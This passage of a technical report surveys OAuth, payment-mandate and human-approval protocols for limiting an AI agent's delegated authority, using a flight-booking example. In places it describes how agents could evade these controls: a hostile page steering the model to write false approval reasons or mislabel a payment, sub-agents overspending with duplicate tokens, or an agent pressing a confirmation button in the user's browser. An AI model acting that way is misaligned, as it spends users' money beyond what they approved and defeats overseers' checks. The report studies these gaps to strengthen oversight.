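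This improves security because powerful tokens exist only when the client needs them. It would also make demotion faster. The payment token in the example lasts 300 seconds, so if the authorization server withdrew that scope, the client's ability to pay would end within five minutes. But the draft defines no message that an overseer could use to request the withdrawal. The client would detect the change only at a later refresh, from a shorter list of scopes or an error.

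This imbalance probably exists partly because a missing permission causes a failure that developers notice and want to fix. An excessive permission causes no trouble until someone misuses it, and by then most people will want to revoke everything.

### A policy engine at the resource server

Arguably, the change should be made in a policy engine rather than in the token. Many services use this kind of software, which checks each call against rules that an administrator can edit at any time. If the travel service adds a rule at 10:10 that this sub-agent may not pay, the next charge fails while the token stays valid and the search continues. The engine can also store the details that the message formats lack, such as when the restriction ends and who may lift it.

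Within one organisation, the best available options for removing part of an agent's authority during a task are Progent and Microsoft's Agent Control Toolkit. Zhou and Zhang describe Progent as a research system that checks the arguments of each tool call and requires approval before its policy can expand. Wu reports that Microsoft's toolkit can give an agent a trust score that determines its access. The score drops quickly when the agent breaks a rule, which automatically reduces that access.

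Removing part of an agent's authority is much harder when several companies run the servers. The OpenID Foundation has standardized how an enforcement point asks a policy engine whether a particular subject may perform a particular action. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records the January vote, 81 to 1 with 25 abstentions. The specification doesn't give an outside overseer a way to change the engine's rules.

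If the travel company, the airline and the payment service each run their own engine, an employer would need all three to recognise the same name for the sub-agent and agree on which of their operations count as paying. Each would also have to accept instructions from an employer that isn't its administrator. They could instead use one shared engine, but then every charge would depend on another company's server being available. Wu warns that differences in trust models and enforcement between domains can leave gaps in control. In the Tokyo booking, the payment service might block the sub-agent at once while the airline still sells it the ticket, because the airline also has the user's card on file and hasn't received the new rule.

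## Can a person limit what an agent passes on to other agents?

In the Tokyo booking, the orchestrator already delegates the job to a booking sub-agent. That sub-agent could pass the ticketing to another company's agent, and the orchestrator could add a second booking sub-agent to speed up the search. The user agreed to one trip under 1,500 dollars and may never learn how many agents can act on that approval.

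A user who wants to control this has four different things to limit:

| Limit | What it bounds | Example in the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | What an agent receives, compared with what the delegating agent held | The sub-agent may pay for flights but not change the user's account |
| Depth | The number of steps away from the user | The booking sub-agent may not appoint a ticketing agent |
| Recipients | Which agents may receive authority | Only agents that the travel company runs |
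| Total | The combined use by all recipients | All bookings together cost at most 1,500 dollars |

A chain can reach ten agents even if each agent passes on narrower permissions than it received. A service can check breadth, depth and recipients from a single credential if it carries the right information. It can't check a limit on total use that way, because the amount left depends on how much other agents have already used.

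### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth's main tool for delegation is token exchange. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defined a request in which a client gives the authorization server one token and receives another. In the booking it could run like this:

1. The orchestrator calls the booking sub-agent and includes its own access token, which identifies the user.
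2. The sub-agent sends that token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, with a credential of its own as the `actor_token`. It can also name the scope it wants and the service where it will use the new token.
3. The authorization server validates both and applies its own policy.
4. The server issues a new token for the payment service.

Decoded and shortened, the new token might contain:

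```
{
  "iss": "travel-login",
  "sub": "user-307",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

As in the on-behalf-of-user draft, `sub` identifies the user and the outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, here the booking sub-agent. The `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, the orchestrator. The most deeply nested actor is always the earliest, so the path runs from the user to the orchestrator to the sub-agent.

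The actor token is optional. Without it, the new token identifies only the user, and the payment service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the user, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even when the sub-agent supplies an actor token, the authorization server can issue a new token that doesn't record both parties. A company can therefore follow the standard and still hide the delegation from the service that would have to limit it.

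### What token exchange leaves to the server

Token exchange doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues only suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce the potential for abuse. In one of their examples, the new token keeps all three of the old token's scopes and expires 3,010 seconds (about 50 minutes) after the old one does. The authorization server may well have a policy against this, but the payment service can't tell from the token whether it does.

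The exchange also does not tightly link the two tokens. If the user revokes the orchestrator's token, the sub-agent's token keeps working unless the authorization server has its own way to pass on the revocation.

The `may_act` claim comes closest to limiting which agents can receive authority. If the orchestrator's token carried `"may_act": {"sub": "booking-agent"}`, the authorization server could refuse an exchange by any other agent. But the claim only identifies a party that may act. It has no field for an amount or a number of further steps, and an expiry time inside it would be meaningless. The standard doesn't require the server to check the claim, and it doesn't define what a missing claim means, so leaving `may_act` out doesn't prohibit delegation.

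A service that receives a token MUST base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the user has stopped trusting the orchestrator, the payment service still may not refuse a token because the orchestrator appears in the token's history. It also may not refuse a token because its chain of nested actors is too long.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that the authorization server already evaluates the delegation before issuing the token, and services that each re-evaluated the history could reach conflicting decisions. But the rule means that only the authorization server can enforce a depth limit, by counting steps in its own records and refusing the next exchange. That works only while one server handles the whole chain. If the ticketing agent's company has its own server, neither company's records cover every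 step.

### A stricter OAuth profile

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), an individual draft from August, keeps token exchange but makes some of these options mandatory. The authorization server MUST reject any scope that the subject token doesn't contain, and the new token MUST NOT expire later than the old one. The server must also bind the new token to a key that the receiving agent holds, keep the user as `sub`, and record the chain of actors. The 50 extra minutes in the example by Jones and colleagues would break the expiry rule.

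Kumar says only that deployments SHOULD limit delegation depth and SHOULD be able to revoke every token derived from one original authorization. Kumar defines no claim for either and leaves the method to each implementer. A user who wants to allow at most two delegation steps therefore has no standard way to set that limit, although the consent page MUST show any "material delegation or transaction constraints" that apply.

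Kumar's draft does not specify a cap on totals across tokens. The latest version moved budgets, audit storage and policy languages out of the part that products must implement in the same way. The draft does advise companies to express financial limits through Rich Authorization Requests, with a clear amount and currency, but a cap in that format applies to one token at a time. Kumar argues that budgets need their own specification and security analysis, and the difficulties with payment protocols described below support that.

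The draft indicates what a careful engineer considers ready to require, but it has little standing. It seeks only Informational status, no working group has adopted it, and Kumar describes its reference implementation, Grantex, as incomplete.

### When the agents belong to different companies

The payment service may have no relationship with the authorization server that approved the delegation. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists ten requirements for a solution but doesn't propose one. The first is that a service must be able to verify, "from the conveyed authority alone", that no step in the chain has broader authority than the one before it. Reece points out that token exchange doesn't offer this. The payment service receives the final scope and the names of the actors, but not what each actor was allowed to do, so it has to trust the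 issuer to have narrowed the authority properly.

Kumar and Reece ask different parties to check breadth. Kumar's rules have the authorization server compare the two tokens, while Reece's requirement would let an airline that had never dealt with that server repeat the comparison itself. Reece's approach is much harder to build, but it would expose a careless or dishonest issuer.

None of the ten requirements includes a limit on depth, recipients or totals. One would make a limit on totals harder to enforce, because it has services decide without calling the organisation where the authority began. Reece wants to avoid such calls because they add delay, create a dependency on another company's server and reveal where the user's agents are active. These are good reasons, but a payment service that never calls another server can't check what a sub-agent has just spent at another service.

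Other drafts try to make the chain itself more reliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that token exchange permits nested actors but has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending and validating the chain. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar inconsistency between kinds of token. A service can't sensibly limit the length of a chain if some issuers record every actor and others record only the last.

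The Agent Passport System, a July draft hosted by the IETF (2026), goes further by describing delegation chains that cannot widen in scope, spending, depth or time. This suggests that a limit on depth can have its own format. Spending is harder to limit, because a rule that no agent can pass on a higher spending limit than its own doesn't by itself stop two agents it delegates to from each spending the full amount.

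### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorization server for every delegation. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are tokens. Anyone holding one can further restrict what it permits without contacting anyone. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

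Suppose the travel service issues a macaroon for the booking. It has a secret key `k`, and `H` is the keyed hash:

```
s0 = H(k,  "trip 5512, user-307")
s1 = H(s0, "amount <= 1500")
s2 = H(s1, "payee = airline")
s3 = H(s2, "amount <= 900")
```

1. The travel service computes `s0` and `s1` and gives the orchestrator the first two lines of text with the code `s1`.
2. The orchestrator adds the condition on the payee. It uses `s1` as the key to compute `s2`, and passes on three lines of text with `s2`.
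3. The booking sub-agent adds a lower cap and gives a ticketing agent all four lines with `s3`.
4. The ticketing agent presents these to the travel service's payment tool. The service starts again from `k`, recomputes the chain and compares its result with `s3`. It then checks that the payment meets every condition.

The 847-dollar fare passes, but a 950-dollar fare fails even though it is below the user's cap. The ticketing agent can't remove the last condition, because it would need `s2` and can't calculate that from `s3`. Adding "amount <= 5000" would not raise its limit, because every condition has to hold.

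The weakness of this method is that any service that can check a macaroon can also create one, because both require the secret key `k`. The travel company therefore wouldn't want to give `k` to an unrelated airline. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each holder receives a private key with the token, uses it to sign an extra block of conditions, and passes on a new private key for the next holder. A service needs only the issuer's public key to verify the whole chain. This comes close to meeting Reece's requirement on breadth, because the airline can inspect every condition that anyone added.

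Neither format counts copies, so the orchestrator can make as many as it likes. If it gives the same three lines and `s2` to two booking sub-agents, each can present a valid 847-dollar payment. A copy needs no extra condition, so it may not show up as a step in the chain, and a depth limit may not catch it. A condition that names the recipient's key would stop other agents from using the copy, but somebody has to add it.

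The agents also have to choose sensible conditions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a research system that combines macaroons with scopes selected by their meaning. They note that the selection may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding that selection. If the model wrongly includes permission to pay in the scope for a flight search, the macaroon will still carry that permission.

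### Delegation as a relation instead of a token

A token describes the delegation as it stood when someone issued or narrowed it. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a June paper from Huawei, propose that services look up the delegation each time an agent acts. Their framework builds on relation-based access control, in which permissions follow from recorded relationships, such as a person being the owner of a document. The basic check is:

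Check(u, ℓ, o) is true if u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

Here u is whoever is asking, o is the object and ℓ is a relation such as "viewer". The set Users(o, ℓ) contains everyone who has that relation to the object, directly or through other relations.

Ibrahim and Li add delegations to this graph as separate relations with conditions attached. An employee might let an email agent read a mailbox only while it runs inside the company's network. Each further delegation must narrow the range of resources, so an agent with access to a folder of proposals could pass on part of the folder but not the budget next to it. The delegations are layered over the company's existing rules without changing them, and an agent's action must satisfy both.

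This suits an overseer better than a long-lived token, because deleting one relation would affect the next check and the graph can show which agents currently depend on which others. VERA, another research system that Zhou and Zhang survey, also handles shared agents. If two orchestrators share a ticketing agent and the user withdraws one delegation, VERA keeps the agent's access as long as an independent path to it remains valid.

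Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs that the overlay preserves existing policies and grants agents only what the delegation model allows, which is good evidence that the design is coherent. They also measured how much time the overlay adds on large synthetic policy models, but these tests don't show whether real users and administrators would set the right limits. The framework needs a current graph at every decision. One company can maintain that for its own agents, but an airline and a payment service would have to share a graph or keep separate ones consistent.

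A condition in the graph could compare a new charge with the amount already spent, but another component would have to supply that amount.

### Why a total needs shared state

The two booking sub-agents described earlier, A and B, each hold a token with the full 1,500-dollar cap. Together they spend 1,694 dollars, although both tokens satisfy every rule on breadth, depth and recipients.

The orchestrator could avoid the problem by splitting the cap, but if each sub-agent gets 750 dollars, neither can buy the ticket. With a split of 900 and 600, only A could buy it, even if B finds it first. The shares must also add up to no more than 1,500 dollars. If the orchestrator enforces this total, the limit depends on the agent it is supposed to restrain. The authorization server could enforce it instead, but it then has to keep a record of what it has already given out. Each share must also cap the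 total of all payments under that token, since a sub-agent with a 900-dollar cap per payment could pay twice.

The alternative is a shared counter, and its timing matters. A service that checks the balance first and records the payment afterwards can fail when two requests arrive together:

| Event | Check first, record afterwards | Reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| A asks to pay $847 | Nothing spent, so the service allows it | The service holds $847, leaving $653 |
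| B asks to pay $847 | Still nothing recorded, so the service allows it | $847 exceeds $653, so the service refuses |
| Payments complete | $1,694 spent | $847 spent |

The service must check the balance and place the hold in one indivisible step, or the same problem returns. Zhou and Zhang report that the proof of the guarantee for Bounded Agents, a research system with per-session budgets, assumes the system decides on requests one at a time.

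A counter also needs to recognise which payments belong together. Token exchange gives A and B separate tokens, and the standard doesn't link either token to a common budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give a non-monetary example in which an agent is allowed only one worker program, but four of its aliases each sign up for a free one. Their design counts together all permissions that share an issuer and a controlling party, so an agent can't reset the count by obtaining a new permission or using another name. In their tests, the reference model accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. However, the design assumes that every acquisition and later use passes through its broker, which a user who deals with several companies can't easily arrange.

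A simple version of the counter already exists for money. A prepaid card with 1,500 dollars on it would stop the second booking regardless of what the agents' tokens allow, because the card issuer keeps the balance. There is usually no equivalent of a card issuer to keep count of emails sent or records deleted.

### A budget inside a payment mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, does have a format for a total, using signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agent Authorization* page explains that an open mandate contains the limits the user approved and names a key belonging to one agent. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. The companies that verify them must refuse if they find a limit they don't recognise, which is safer than the usual practice of ignoring unknown fields.

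AP2's *Payment Mandate* page distinguishes a cap on one payment from a cap on several. For the booking, the limits might be:

```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD", "max": 150000 },
  { "type": "payment.budget",
    "currency": "USD", "max": 1500.00 },
  { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
    "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 2 }
]
```

The `payment.budget` rule adds the new amount to the sum of earlier payments under the mandate and compares the result with `max`. The first fare brings the total to 847, which passes, but the second fare of 847 would bring it to 1,694, which fails. After approving a payment, the verifier MUST add it to the running total.

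The two caps above use different units, because AP2 defines the range in cents and gives the budget as a decimal number without stating a unit. A closed mandate would state the fare as 84,700 cents. A verifier that compared that directly with a budget of 1500.00 would refuse every flight, while one that read a budget of 150000 as dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount. Kumar's advice to make amounts unambiguous therefore seems sound.

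A wallet provider, a card network and the merchant's payment processor may all verify the mandate, but AP2 also doesn't specify which of them keeps the running total of spending against the budget. It has no step for reserving money while a payment is in progress. Instead, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tells the shopping agent not to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Read literally, this would also forbid the repeated payments that the recurrence rule allows.

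This leaves much of the work to the agent. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that "the non-deterministic portion of the Shopping Agent" must avoid signing overlapping mandates, whereas the payment companies MAY reject them. The non-deterministic portion is the language model, which a hostile web page can influence. The wording is probably a mistake, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats all agents as potential attackers and suggests that ordinary code check each mandate before signing it. Even with that check, the company that runs the agent would be enforcing the user's limit on its own agent.

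Farigate's *What your agent platform must present* explains that its gate for checking mandates records the budget but doesn't yet enforce it, because that requires memory of earlier payments. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes a more advanced beta feature in Dakota's own system, which adds up payments to all payees, including payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made. The cap covers one agent, though, so it might not catch A and B.

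AP2 doesn't solve the case of two sub-agents either. It leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, and it ties each open mandate to a single agent's key. Sub-agents A and B would each need their own mandate, with its own running total, so both $847 payments would pass. It is safest for the orchestrator to hold the only payment mandate while the sub-agents just recommend flights. This makes delegation somewhat less convenient, but it keeps all the spending under one total.

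### Reserving money before the payment

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, supply the reservation step that AP2 lacks. They work for ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment services, and they describe the design of its own protocol. A record of the agent's authority states the limits for each transaction and in total, the permitted payees, and a rule on whether the agent may delegate further. For the booking, a payment would go through these steps:

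1. Sub-agent A proposes the 847-dollar payment.
2. The system checks A's authority, the payment's details and any approval it needs.
3. It reserves 847 dollars of the user's budget in one indivisible operation.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this exact payment, and expires soon.
5. The component that connects to the card or bank network uses up the credential and sends the payment.

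If B proposes the same fare after step 3, only 653 dollars remain, so B gets no credential. This stops the second payment even if a hostile page controls both sub-agents, because neither can pay without a credential. It works only if both sub-agents' records point to the same budget. If the company set up a separate 1,500-dollar budget for each, the system would correctly reserve money from both budgets and allow both payments.

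A reservation needs a way to end. If A's credential expires unused, the system should release the 847 dollars so that B can buy the ticket. If the network fails after step 5 and nobody knows whether the airline received the money, the system has to be more careful, because releasing the hold too early could allow a second purchase and keeping it too long could block a legitimate one.

The design is convincing on this point, though Blackburn and colleagues illustrate it with a scenario and report no experiment. It also depends on a central service that tracks every payment under the budget. That gives the overseer one place to enforce the total spending limit, but Reece wants to avoid this kind of dependency between companies.

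For the standards and drafts that address delegation, the verdicts are:

| Text | Breadth | Depth | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Assemblable | Absent | Assemblable with `may_act` | Absent |
| Kumar's profile | Specified | Advised | Assemblable with `may_act` | Absent |
| Reece's requirements | Advised | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AP2, version 0.2 | Absent between agents | Absent | Absent between agents | Specified within one mandate, absent across several |

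### Work can move without a credential

Even a complete set of limits would apply only to authority passed on through credentials. If the user forbids the booking sub-agent to appoint other agents, it can still send the passenger's details to a ticketing agent, receive an answer and make the payment itself. The payment service would receive a request from one authorised agent, with no further delegation recorded. A depth limit therefore restricts which agents can act directly on the user's account, but other agents can still influence what those agents do.

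Reece also notes that rules on delegated authority assume the agent has no other route to the same resource. If the sub-agent can also reach the user's logged-in browser session, it can buy the ticket there, and the payment service can't refuse the purchase because it looks like the user's own. The company that runs the agent therefore has to remove such routes.

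## Can a protocol make an agent wait for a human decision?

The booking sub-agent has found the 847-dollar fare and is about to pay. A protocol that holds the payment until a human decides has to settle five things:

- **Trigger:** which component decides that this payment needs a human.
- **Approver:** whether the question goes to the user, a manager or someone else.
- **Display:** what that person sees before answering, and who wrote it.
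- **Binding:** whether a yes covers this payment or every payment for the next hour.
- **Silence:** what happens if nobody answers.

An approval button in the travel application can settle all five for one company's product, but the payment service can't identify who pressed it. The IETF's August 2026 draft, *Authorization use cases*, lists "approval of final action parameters at execution time" as a requirement for agent authorization. The published standards nearly meet this requirement, and several individual drafts try to meet it fully.

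### Asking on a separate device

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines CIBA for cases where the client can't send the user to a login page in a browser. Its examples are a call-centre worker checking a caller's identity, a bank teller checking a customer's, and a shopper approving a card payment on a phone. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* profile, which adapts CIBA for financial services, adds the example of paying at a fuel station.

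For the flight, the request might contain:

```
scope            = openid payments.create
login_hint       = user-307
binding_message  = TRIP-5512
requested_expiry = 300
```

1. The sub-agent's software, as the client, sends this request directly to the authorization server. It must include exactly one hint that identifies the user.
2. The server replies at once with an identifier for the request and the number of seconds it will stay open.
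3. The server contacts the user's phone. The user logs in there and approves or refuses.
4. Meanwhile the client asks for the result at intervals, by default every five seconds. A client can also register to receive a notification, or to have the server deliver the tokens directly.
5. If the user approves, the server issues an access token and perhaps a refresh token. If the user refuses or doesn't answer in time, the client gets an error and no token.

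CIBA is safe when the user doesn't respond, although the 120 seconds in the sample response by Fernandez and colleagues would be too short for someone in a meeting. It is weaker at showing the user what they are approving. The binding message is meant to let a shopper check that the phone and the till are dealing with the same transaction, and it should be short and use plain characters, so it is poorly suited to describing the flight. A booking that runs in the background also gives the user no second screen to compare with the phone.

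The user's approval may also cover too much because, as with MCP's step-up authorization, the new token would work for any payment the scope allows. A refresh token would make that access last longer. CIBA allows additional parameters, so a company could add Rich Authorization Requests to show the user the payment's amount and payee and limit the token to both.

The trigger is the hardest part to fix because only the client can start the exchange. A sub-agent that already holds a token with `payments.create` doesn't need to ask anyone. To prevent this, the authorization server would have to withhold that permission until the user approved a particular payment. Companies can build escalation this way, but CIBA doesn't specify it.

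### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend CIBA for human approval. The authorization server can decide that a request needs explicit confirmation, and it SHOULD then either refuse the request or obtain further authorization from the user. Many agent applications already have approval buttons, but the agent MUST NOT treat a click on one as sufficient authorization by itself. The click MUST be bound to a "verifiable authorization grant" from the authorization server.

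This is a good rule because the software that requests the payment also reports the click, so an attacker who controlled that software could fake a click. The travel application can keep its button, but pressing it should start a request that the authorization server handles. The drawback is that the user may have to approve the same flight twice, once in the application and once on the phone.

In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues advise human escalation and suggest CIBA for it. They also note that CIBA only provides for requests that the client starts, which "doesn't map well" to confirmation in the middle of a task, and that more specification work may be necessary. In the booking, the payment service may be the first to detect that a charge needs approval, but CIBA gives it no message for telling the client.

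MCP's elicitation feature lets the server start the exchange. The payment server requests input, and the host shows the user the question and returns the answer. This is useful for getting a missing passport number or a choice of seat. But using it to approve a payment has the weakness that Kasselman and colleagues identify, because the answer comes back through the host.

### Why a fresh login is not approval

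Another published standard, RFC 9470, has a name that suggests it would help. It defines step-up authentication, in which a service refuses a token because the login behind it was too weak or too long ago. The user logs in again, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the client receives a new token that records how and when this happened. (MCP's step-up authorization is different, since it adds scopes.)

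In May 2026, Mohamad Khalil Yossif asked whether the OAuth group's new charter would cover proof that a human had approved a particular action. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, a chair of the group, raised RFC 9470 in response. Yossif replied that the standard ties a login to a token but doesn't tie a person to an action. Once the service has its fresh token, that token "can authorize N subsequent actions the user never saw". The area director, Cooley (2026), joined the same thread to announce a change to the charter.

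Yossif runs a company that sells an alternative, in which the user's phone signs the amount and recipient at the moment of the action. The argument holds despite this commercial interest, because neither a login time nor an authentication level describes a payment. Shekh-Yusef thought the problem was within the OAuth group's scope even under its old charter, but noted that Yossif's document was not yet a specification.

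### CHEQ: the service holds the call

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) starts with an example of a misunderstanding. A user discusses business class and coach at length with a travel agent application, then says "go ahead and book it". The model books business class, which the user can't afford.

CHEQ puts the confirmation outside the model. For the Tokyo flight it would run like this:

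1. The sub-agent asks the payment service to charge 847 dollars.
2. The service recognises the caller as an agent and finds a rule that requires confirmation. It replies with HTTP status 202, meaning that it has accepted the request but not completed it, and supplies three web addresses.
3. The travel application opens one of these addresses, which belongs to a confirmation server, in the user's browser. The user logs in.
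4. The confirmation server uses the second address to fetch a signed description of the payment from the payment service, and shows it to the user. The description includes the operation, its exact inputs, the price and an explanation in ordinary language.
5. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the description to the payment service.
6. The sub-agent checks the third address until the result appears there.

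This is much closer to what the user needs than CIBA. The payment service triggers the question and supplies the description, so a manipulated model can't present a 1,400-dollar fare as an 847-dollar one. The user or the service can decide in advance which actions need confirmation. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of flights over 100 dollars. The same procedure can keep private data from the model. For example, a bank could offer a tool that only starts a transfer, and collect the account numbers on its own page.

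However, the service has to know that an agent is calling. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking the client ID, the network address or the service account, but none of these would reveal an agent using the user's logged-in browser. CHEQ also doesn't try to verify that whoever confirms is human. It relies on the login, so an agent controlling that browser might be able to press the confirmation button too. A passkey prompt on the user's phone would be harder for the agent to get past.

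CHEQ was also unfinished. It left the signature format undecided and set no time limit for an answer, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected MCP to need an extension to carry the three addresses. They last revised the draft in October 2025, and it expired the following April.

### A challenge for one transaction

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, use OAuth tokens to do much the same job. Three of the four also worked on the AIMS draft, and their proposal supplies the message from service to client that CIBA lacks. When the sub-agent tries to pay, the payment service refuses and returns a signed challenge. With some routine fields left out and the names shortened, it might contain:

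```
{
  "iss": "payment-service",
  "aud": "payment-login",
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "txn": "trip-5512-payment-1",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "payment", "actions": ["initiate"],
      "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD",
                            "amount": "847.00" },
      "creditorName": "Airline" }
  ],
  "reason": "This payment needs approval.",
  "act": { "sub": "booking-agent" }
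}
```

1. The sub-agent passes the challenge to the travel application, which is the client, without changing it.
2. The client checks the signature and may show the user the contents. The user can stop here, before the authorization server learns about the payment.
3. The client sends the challenge to the authorization server named in `aud`.
4. That server decides who must approve, shows them the payment and waits. The client keeps asking for the result.
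5. After an approval, the server issues a short-lived access token for this payment, with the same transaction identifier. It may narrow what the challenge describes but MUST NOT broaden it.
6. The sub-agent tries again with the new token. The payment service checks that the token matches the challenge and the payment.

A refusal and an expired request each have their own error code, and neither produces a token. The payment service SHOULD accept the token only once when an action has a high impact or when repeating it would have a further effect, such as a second charge. If the fare rises to 870 dollars while the user is deciding, the approval no longer matches and the sub-agent needs a new one. This protects the user's money, but they could lose the seat because the challenge doesn't reserve the fare.

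Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the client and the authorization server from basing a decision, or what they display, on the agent's description of its own request unless the signed challenge supports that description. This prevents an attack in which a hostile page gets the model to label a deposit to a stranger as an airline fee.

The draft has two gaps. First, the payment service MUST NOT send a challenge unless the agent has signalled that it supports challenges or the service knows this in some other way. The service can still refuse an agent that sends no signal, but that agent won't learn how to get approval. Second, the draft doesn't guarantee that a human decides, since the approving party can be a "policy decision point", which is software. It is an individual draft, and the June version expires on 27 December 2026.

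### AAuth: asking for a permission and waiting

In *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), the agent asks for a permission instead of a payment. The IETF's *AI Authorization (AAuth)* slides address two separate problems. The first, nicknamed the "truck driver problem", is how to get a token for a caller who has only a telephone. The second is how a long-running agent can choose a scope it needs and get a human to approve it.

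In the booking, the sub-agent would send the authorization server the scope `payments.create` and a reason, such as "to pay for the Tokyo flight". The server looks up a plain-language description of the scope from the payment service and gives the sub-agent a code. It then contacts the human by whatever means it has, shows them the reason and the description, and checks their identity. The sub-agent waits, either by checking every few seconds or by keeping a connection open. In the sample messages, the request lasts ten minutes and the resulting token lasts 15 minutes.

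The model can't alter the description of the permission that the human sees, but the agent writes the reason, and the server MUST repeat it word for word. A model that has read a hostile page could therefore write a persuasive but false reason. Rosomakho and colleagues would not let the server rely on it. The human's answer also covers the whole scope for 15 minutes, not just the Tokyo flight.

AAuth makes an agent wait for authority, which is useful when the agent starts with very little authority, but it doesn't pause individual payments. Rosenberg and White let the draft expire in April 2026 with part of the message format still blank, although engineers still discuss it.

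### Evidence and countersignatures

In *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) observes that a service can refuse a call but has no standard way to tell the agent what approval is missing. Schrock proposes a message with HTTP status 428 that lists the evidence the service requires. For the flight, this might be a receipt showing that a human authorised the payment within the last 300 seconds. The sub-agent obtains the receipt and presents it with any other evidence, and the service applies its own policy. If any evidence is still missing or out of date, the service sends a new challenge for the same payment.

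The challenge contains a digest, a short code calculated from the exact details of the payment. The payment service MUST calculate it from its own record and never copy it from the agent. A receipt for 847 dollars to the airline would then be useless for any other amount or payee. Each challenge also carries a random value that works for only one attempt, so an agent can't save up challenges and answer them later.

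Schrock leaves communication with the human to other protocols and mentions a CHEQ-style confirmation as one way to get the receipt. The service doesn't have to pay even when the evidence is complete, so it can still apply a fraud check or an emergency stop. A reference implementation exists, but the document is an individual draft, is intended only for Informational status, and expires on 4 January 2027.

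*counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) defines the human's answer itself. The agent signs an Intent, a request that describes the action and lists the permitted approvers, how many must agree, a time limit and a default outcome. An Intent gives the agent no authority. Each approver signs an approval or rejection with a key that the service relaying the messages doesn't hold. A dishonest operator of that service could delay a request that needs several approvers, but couldn't forge their answers.

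In one of Kumaresan's examples, which is similar to the flight example, an agent asks to release a payment to a supplier, and a financial controller has 600 seconds to answer. The controller doesn't respond, so the default of "reject" applies and the system records a signed receipt for the timeout. The agent writes this default into the Intent. If the default could be "approve", an agent could get a payment approved by asking while the controller was asleep. A payment service should therefore check the default, the approvers and the time limit against its own rules. Kumaresan's draft is another individual draft with Informational status, valid until 22 January 2027.

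Measured against the test for human escalation, the texts compare as follows:

| Text | Who decides | What a yes covers | If nobody answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | The user the client names | A scope, or one payment with additions | No token | Assemblable |
| AIMS draft | The user | Depends on the grant | No token, if CIBA is used | Advised |
| RFC 9470 | The user, who only logs in | Nothing specific | No new token | Absent |
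| CHEQ | The user | One action | Not stated | Specified in part |
| Transaction challenge | Whoever the authorization server selects | One action | No token | Specified, but software may decide |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | The user or a staff member | A scope | No token | Absent for a single call |
| Evidence challenge | Left to other protocols | One action | Challenge expires | Assemblable |
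| counter-sign | Named approvers | One action | Signed default | Specified |

The specifications rated best on making an agent wait for a human decision have the least formal standing. CIBA and RFC 9470 are finished standards, and a working group backs the AIMS draft, but the rest are individual drafts.

### May software approve on the user's behalf?

Under Kumar's OAuth profile for delegated agents, an automated policy decision MAY deny a request, narrow it or require escalation, but it MUST NOT replace the user's authenticated approval. This rule matters because a company that finds human approval slow will be tempted to let a policy engine answer instead. In the booking, a policy engine could refuse the 847-dollar charge, reduce the permitted amount or send the question to the user, but it could not consent on the user's behalf.

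Kumar's reason is that the party asking for authority could otherwise approve its own request. The same reasoning excludes a developer's API key, which proves who wrote the agent but not what the user wants. The authorization server must check the user's identity separately and tie each approval or denial to one request.

The rule has an exception when the authority belongs to an organisation and a separate model explicitly allows it. MCP's enterprise extension, which replaces the employee's consent page with the employer's rules, would need that exception. The exception seems reasonable for a business trip, since the employer is paying, but much less so if the agent can also access the employee's private email.

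Kumar's rule applies only to the authorization request, when the user grants access. Once a user has granted `payments.create` for a month, the agent can make many payments in that month without asking again. Combining the rule with the transaction challenge would work better, because each consequential payment would then require its own authorization request, which software could refuse but not approve.

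### Sending the decision to a supervisor

For a business trip, the right person to ask may be the employee's manager, which CIBA handles badly. The client can name anyone the authorization server recognises, but the resulting tokens normally represent the person who logged in. If the sub-agent named the manager, it would receive some of the manager's authority when it only needed the manager's approval to use the employee's authority.

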